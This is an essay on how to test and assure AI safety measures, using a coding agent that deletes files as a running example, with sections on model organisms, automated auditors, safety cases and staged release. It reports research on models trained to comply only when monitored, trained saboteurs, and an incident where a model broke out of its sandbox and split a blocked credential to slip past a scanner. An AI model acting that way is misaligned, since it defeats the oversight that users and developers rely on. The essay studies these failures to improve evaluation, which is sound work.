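Several studies suggest that many existing model organisms don't meet this standard. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools for reading a model's internals detected it much more easily in some than in others. Mixing the quirk into one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, often made it harder to detect.

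Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many public model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from and have less consistent preferences. Some also repeat their training material. In one group, 15% of replies mentioned the fictional AI model or company from its training documents. Critics replied that the evidence of damage was weak. A model trained to flatter people or write poetically will score lower on some tests, and the group repeating its training material had also learned to answer without its usual reasoning format.

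The leaks are a more serious problem for audits. Another team reported that an auditor using a tool that detects such leaks found the planted behaviour 73% of the time in one public collection, more than with any other tool. The tool might do much worse on a model that developed a flaw naturally, because that model would have no such documents to leak.

Damage to a model organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two public collections of model organisms and found that one simple tool for reading a model's internals worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities.

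In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a more natural failure. They gave the model Kimi K2.6 traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce, such as a goal of helping as many people as possible and knowledge of how oversight works. They showed it no examples of scheming. Then they rewarded it for good work and for following a company rule that made it less helpful to users, such as recommending a more expensive plan than the user needed. Every training session was monitored.

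Before the training, the model followed the rule more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The reward neither favoured nor penalised this pattern, because a model that always followed the rule would earn the same score as one that followed it only when monitored. A safety measure that developers train and test only in monitored sessions could have the same problem.

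This organism is not entirely natural either, because the researchers worded the tasks partly to bring out reasoning about oversight. In two of the three tasks, a control model without the implanted traits developed no gap, so the reward alone did not cause the gap. The result also did not appear in Nemotron, another family of models.

Model organisms can also show that a safety measure makes matters worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a 2026 study, found that consistency training can do this, using four kinds of organism. One kind was trained only on conversations in which the model agreed with a user who was right. The researchers then checked whether it also agreed with users who were wrong.

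### Automated auditors

An automated auditor holds many conversations with the model under test and looks for misbehaviour. The first release of Anthropic's *Petri* examined 14 frontier models using 111 starting instructions. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and better protection against evaluation awareness. A person can confirm a failure the auditor finds by reading the transcript. If the auditor finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often it detects failures that exist.

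Researchers can measure this hit rate on model organisms, because they know which behaviours they planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an auditor that found seven of ten. With so few behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 35% to 93%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Using ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. These figures are generous because the auditor knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it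 from demonstrations.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. It runs one audit with a 58% hit rate and finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.42}{0.1\times0.42+0.9}\approx4.5\%$$

Repeating the audit may not help much, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the auditor identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If each run had an independent 58% chance of success, five runs would miss a behaviour only 1.3% of the time, but an auditor that never tries the right kind of situation will keep missing it.

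*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign models in the test. A human auditor who didn't know which were which used transcripts and reports from an automated auditor to identify all five correctly within two hours.

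On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its overall report left them out, and averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured their scores. A company that reads only an auditor's summary could therefore miss a failure that the auditor had found.

Catching all three saboteurs is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 63% of such models, and the researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

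These hit rates don't apply directly to the coding agent, because its failure is far rarer than the planted behaviours. The company could measure a more relevant hit rate by training a copy of the agent to delete protected files only in an unusual situation, such as a project with linked folders, and checking how often the auditor finds this behaviour.

### Testbeds and failures too dangerous to observe

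Model organisms are models deliberately made misaligned so that researchers can study them. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that they let researchers practise on misalignment they know how to detect, before they face models whose behaviour people can't reliably judge. He suspects that the strongest evidence for a future training method will have to come from careful tests on model organisms. In his view, the misalignment seen so far has been the easy kind, because models wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly in staged scenarios.

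Critics object that too much will change between failures people can survive and failures they can't. An AI system capable of seizing power would have greater abilities than the models in today's tests, and opportunities those models never had. It might also be able to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. If a safety measure had to survive ten such changes, with an independent 95% chance of surviving each, it would survive all ten only about 60% of the time. In the comments on Hubinger's essay, one critic adds that testing a clever fix on AI systems too weak to kill anyone can't verify that the fix will work on stronger ones.

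One reply, also from the comments, is that developers can learn from many failures, as bridge builders do, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. The critics doubt that the changes will come slowly enough, or one at a time.

Another reply is that every test differs from real use in some way, so the critics need to explain why a particular difference would make the measure fail. A model's greater ability alone might not make it fail. A model working against its developers is a much better reason for concern, because it would behave well in tests so that it could misbehave later. On this view, developers should use the period when failures are survivable to make sure their models are not working against them.

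Developers can also use several measures at once. If three measures each have a 60% chance of surviving the changes and fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one survives. As with other redundant safeguards, that independence is doubtful, especially if researchers developed the measures on the same model organisms.

The objection is strongest when the model being tested can tell a real opportunity from a staged one, because the test then can't present an opportunity the model believes is real. The objection has little force for the coding agent, because losing a file does customers limited harm and the company can compare its test results with about 100 real deletions a week.

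### A protocol for the coding agent

The company should begin with the causes of those real deletions. If it sorts one week's 100 cases and finds that 20 were deliberate, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 13% to 29%. It can write separate provocations for each cause, such as full disks for deliberate deletions and similar file names for mix-ups. If the training cuts deliberate deletions 40-fold and the others by a quarter, as in the earlier example, the company would forecast that deletions in real use will fall by 34% to 46%. This assumes that the training affects natural and provoked cases of each cause equally.

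To check that assumption, the company can vary the strength of the provocation. Suppose retraining divides the odds of a deletion by ten. If the natural rate is one in 100,000, retraining cuts it tenfold. But if a test is so tempting that the old agent deletes the file in 95% of sessions, the retrained agent would still delete it in 66%, and the training would look almost useless. If the old agent's rate were 10%, the cut would be ninefold, much closer to the natural effect. The company should therefore test several strengths. If the reduction shrinks as the provocation gets weaker, the training may work mainly on blatant cases and help customers less than the test suggests.

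The old agent has to do the same tasks as the retrained one, again with graders who don't know which is which. If the old agent doesn't delete any files, the tasks haven't provoked the failure, and a clean result from the retrained agent doesn't show that the retraining worked. The company could also test a version with an earlier safety measure whose effect in real use it already knows, as the Oxford researchers did with the older typhoid vaccine. Some tasks should require deleting a file, because an agent that never deletes anything would pass all the others.

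As with the hard tasks, the company should keep some provocations out of training, including some for causes that the training did not address. People who had no part in the retraining should write them. If the agent improves on full disks but not on linked folders, the company should assume that the agent has not improved on other unfamiliar causes either.

The last check is for evaluation awareness. Suppose both versions delete the file in 25% of sessions where they don't suspect a test and in none where they do. If retraining only made the agent suspect a test in 80% of test sessions instead of 20%, the deletion rate in testing would fall from 20% to 5%, but customers would lose as many files as before.

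The company can check for this by building each task twice, once around an invented project and once around a copy of a real one, and using a judge model to confirm that the copy is harder to recognise as a test. If the retrained agent's advantage shrinks on the realistic tasks, awareness of being tested probably explains part of it. If the advantage stays the same, awareness is a less likely explanation, unless the agent recognises both kinds of task as tests.

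## Combining the evidence and checking it after release

The company may now have several favourable results for its retrained agent. The agent rarely deletes protected files on hard tasks, an estimate based on a less safe variant puts the agent's failure rate near one in a million, and provoked deletions have become much rarer. How much these results prove together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

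### Checks that share a blind spot

Suppose the company has three checks, and each one passes 10% of the safety measures that don't work. If the checks err independently, a measure that doesn't work gets past all three with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same measures, the probability is 10%, because the second and third checks catch nothing the first one missed.

Even a small shared blind spot has a large effect. In this table, each check still misses 10% of useless measures, and its misses outside the blind spot are independent of the others':

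| Useless measures that no check can detect | Useless measures that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

More checks with the same blind spot would not improve the lower rows.

The coding agent's checks could easily share a weakness. If the retrained agent deletes files inside long scripts and the grader misses it, the hard tasks, the less safe variant and the provoked failures will all make the agent look safer than it is. The same happens if nobody has listed linked folders as a possible cause of failure, or if the agent recognises all the tests. Customers' reports of lost files have other weaknesses, but they don't depend on the grader or on anyone's list of causes.

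The company could look for a blind spot shared by all three checks by building 30 versions of the agent with useless safety measures and running every check on each. If the checks are independent, the chance that even one of the 30 would pass all three is only 3%, so a single pass would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. If none passed, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 such versions, with none passing.

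Outside evaluators may notice a weakness that insiders have missed. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. But an outside team that relied on the same graders and transcripts could inherit their errors.

### Safety cases and bumpers

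A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. For the coding agent, the claim that retraining cut deletions might rest on four others:

- Deletions from the known causes have become rarer.
- Deletions from other causes have not become more common.
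- The company detects most of the deletions that occur.
- The test sessions resemble customers' sessions.

The main claim depends on all four claims being true, so the doubts about them add up. If the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 81% sure of all four if they are independent, and could be as little as 80% sure if they are not. Writing out the argument makes this visible, whereas a list of favourable results can hide that nobody checked the second claim.

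When safety arguments are redundant, one can hold even if another fails. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two such arguments, called "legs". One shows that the developers followed excellent practices, and the other relies on independent measures such as statistical testing.

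Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes redundant checks for AI systems roughly as capable as a human expert. Developers would audit a model repeatedly during training, using many methods in parallel, such as reading its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If any method gave a warning, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. Monitoring after release would give them more chances to catch a problem.

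No single method would be reliable enough, but the essay argues that half a dozen good ones should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in such a system. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal activity, and distinguish real opportunities from staged ones. This is a reasonable argument that the methods have different weaknesses. The essay accepts that the argument is less convincing for models that reason much better than people, and that taking this approach largely means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

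It also warns that every retraining puts selection pressure on the checks, because developers keep trying until a model passes. How much this matters depends on how often training produces a good model. Suppose the checks pass every good model and 0.1% of bad ones. If half of all attempts produce a good model, only about 0.1% of the models that pass are bad. If only one attempt in 1,000 produces a good model, about half of the models that pass are bad. A long series of failed attempts should therefore make developers more suspicious of the model that finally passes.

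OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) also combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment (which includes deployment simulation), and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for misbehaviour. Fixed tests allow comparisons between releases but can't find a failure that nobody anticipated, which an auditor might. A model that recognised tests could do well in both fixed tests and audits, so monitoring of real use is the most likely of the three to expose it.

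### Assuming the worst prior that fits

A safety case still leaves the company with a judgement like "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million". Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others at City, University of London, turns such a judgement into an upper bound on the probability of failure. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion from the system's record of use.

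The simplest case needs no data. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the assessor has confidence $p_L$ that the failure rate is at most $q_L$, and is certain that it is no worse than $q_H$. The chance of a failure in the next use is then at most

$$p_Lq_L+(1-p_L)q_H$$

If we are 99% confident that the failure rate is one in a billion, and assume a worst case of one in 1,000 otherwise, the expected failure rate is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Bishop and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong a carefully reviewed safety claim can be.

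For the coding agent, 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, with a worst case of one in 1,000, gives a bound of about one in 10,000. That is ten times the old agent's failure rate. Strengthening the main claim to one in a billion would barely change the bound, but adding a fallback claim would lower it much more. If the company could also show a 90% chance that the new agent is no worse than the old one even if the main claim is wrong, the bound would fall to about one in 85,000.

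Use without failures then lowers the bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out how much of it an assessor needs to be confident in a ceiling. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a goal $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher ceiling that the assessor wants to claim. After $n$ uses without a failure, the worst-case confidence in that ceiling is

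$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The prior behind this formula has only two points. It puts the favourable probability exactly at the goal, the highest failure rate that the stated belief allows, and the rest just above the ceiling, where a bad system is most likely to produce a clean record.

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that its retrained agent fails in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions, and its goal was one in a million. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives:

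| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 83% | 148,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

The rule of three requires 300,000 sessions regardless of prior evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less testing when the prior evidence is good and more when it is weak.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence mainly on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. If nine of the company's ten earlier safety measures met their goals in real use, a simple estimate of the prior confidence is $(9+1)/(10+2)$, or 83%. If the company's prior confidence already rests on 20,000 clean test sessions, it can't also count those sessions towards the 148,000, because that would use the same evidence twice.

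A single deletion raises the number of sessions required from 83,000 to about 770,000. The company then also has to state the lowest failure rate it thinks possible, say one in 100 million. The worst prior moves the favourable 90% down to that rate, because an agent that good would hardly ever delete a file, so the deletion is strong evidence that the agent isn't that good.

The worst-case prior depends on the question. After 10,000 clean sessions, the prior that gives the highest average failure rate places the company's 10% doubt on a failure rate of about one in 9,500. Someone who reused that prior to calculate confidence in the one-in-100,000 ceiling would get 96% and stop testing, although the correct worst case is 91%. Zhao and colleagues warn that using a worst-case prior from another question always makes the result too optimistic.

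The method also cannot use confidence that the agent meets its goal to support a ceiling below that goal, however long the agent runs without a failure. Its formula assumes that sessions are independent, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

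### Releasing the agent in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a self-driving car, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow it. The usual solution is to start with a small deployment and expand it as the record of safe use grows, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping.

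How fast the company should expand depends on the chance that the next stage will pass without a failure. Salako and Muhammad also derive the worst case for this chance. If the company is 90% sure that the agent meets its goal and has seen 20,000 clean sessions, the next 20,000 have at least a 95% chance of being clean. For the next 200,000, that minimum drops to 76%, partly because even an agent that just meets the goal has an 18% chance of deleting a file in that many sessions.

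A plan for the coding agent could have three stages. The first is for staff and volunteers whose files the company has backed up. The second and third cover about 3% and 10% of one week's relevant customer sessions. The last three columns show the chance that each stage stops the release, depending on the agent's true failure rate:

| Sessions | Deletions that stop the release | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
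|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 300,000 | 2 | 4% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 2% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An agent that meets the goal passes all three stages 93% of the time, while an agent that the retraining left unchanged passes about once in 600 attempts. The first stage is too small to distinguish between these two agents, but it protects well against one far worse than the old agent. If the new agent had a failure rate of one in 10,000 and were released to everyone, customers would lose about 1,000 files in the first week. The staged plan would almost always stop the release after one or two lost files.

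In the last stage, the company should randomly assign some customers to the new agent and leave the rest with the old one. This avoids the bias of historical controls, and the old agent's nine million sessions will produce about 90 deletions. If the new agent were no better, it would have only about a 1.3% chance of three or fewer deletions in its million sessions. Three deletions would also put the 95% ceiling on its deletion rate at 7.8 per million sessions, below the old agent's rate of ten. A direct comparison before release would have needed more than two million simulated sessions to provide the same evidence.

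AI companies already separate some of these stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research in sealed-off test environments, closely monitored use by its own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods exposed misbehavior that the company's tests had not captured.

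In one incident, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but instructions that came with the task called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, then made the submission. In another incident, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

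OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

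The replay is weak evidence about other failures because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the replayed incidents in mind. Those incidents were also common enough for a limited group of users to encounter. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions would probably not have appeared at that stage.

A company that changes its agent after a stop also has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues work through the case of a self-driving car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough in their example for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are 99% sure that the second version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality to justify the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than the first version needed, because the first version started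 with strong evidence that it met its safety goal, while the second has only a comparison with the first. For the coding agent, the simplest policy after a substantial change is to start again from the first stage.

### Failures that nobody has noticed

All the stopping rules depend on the company finding out about deletions. If it detects only some of them, useless retraining becomes much more likely to get through all three stages:

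| Share of deletions detected | Chance that useless retraining passes | Ceiling after three detected deletions in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 7.8 per million |
| 50% | 13% | 16 per million |
| 20% | 72% | 39 per million |

It can also take a long time to detect and report a failure. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A count of known incidents of this kind in August would have missed it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

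Suppose customers take three weeks on average to notice that the coding agent has deleted a file. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, customers would have noticed only about 15% of the deletions by the end of a one-week stage. The company should wait for late reports before it expands the release, or compare each project's files automatically before and after every session.

It can measure how many deletions its monitoring misses by deliberately deleting files in dummy accounts and counting how many the monitoring finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. At 66%, three detected deletions in the last stage would give a ceiling of about 12 per million, which is no longer below the old agent's rate. The planted deletions also have to resemble real ones, including those inside long scripts.

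The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. They show that if a log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use it cautiously. The coding agent's log should likewise record whether each deletion was deliberate or a mix-up, which files were lost, and how the company found out.

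### Makena

Drug regulators also approve products before the evidence is complete. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition because it improves a surrogate endpoint, but the maker must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women by Meis and colleagues (2003), 36% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA approved Makena in 2011, treating fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies.

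The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women and reported its results in 2019. It found no clear benefit for the babies and no effect on the surrogate. In the hormone group, 11.0% of women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The women in PROLONG were at lower risk than those in the first trial, so it didn't rule out a benefit for some high-risk women, but it didn't support the approval. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, 12 years after approving it and four years after PROLONG reported its results.

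Approval had made the confirmatory trial harder to run. American doctors were already prescribing the hormone, and few women wanted to risk a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. A software company can create the same problem by giving every customer the new agent at once, which leaves no one using the old agent for comparison. It should also decide in advance when the confirmatory count is due and what result will make it restore the old version. Otherwise, a disappointing result may lead to a long argument while customers keep using the agent.

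### When one failure is too many

Staged release suits the coding agent because the harm from each deletion is limited, backups can often undo it, and the company can learn from it. A few customers may lose files before the company stops the release, but stopping it protects many others. Stopping after the first failure would be too late if that failure could kill thousands of people.

Monitoring real use can't provide enough reassurance in advance either, because users would be exposed to the risk long before there was enough data to show that it was acceptable. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in a billion sessions. At 10 million sessions a week, there is a 41% chance of at least one within a year. A first week without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 3.3 million sessions, and a full year without one would lower that bound only to one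 in 170 million.

Counting near misses can partly make up for the lack of observed failures. If a permission rule blocks dangerous actions, the company can count the attempts without suffering the harm. But blocked attempts are a surrogate for actual failures, and their absence is little evidence against failures that would bypass the rule. Monitoring also works less well if a model can delay a dangerous action until it predicts the action will succeed, since there may be no near misses to count.

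For such failures, the developer has to base the release decision on evidence gathered before release, using the least favourable prior that the evidence allows. If the resulting bound on the probability of failure is too high, the developer can remove the model's ability to cause the harm, for example by denying it access to the system concerned. If the developer can't do that, or can't show that the restriction holds, it should not release the model.
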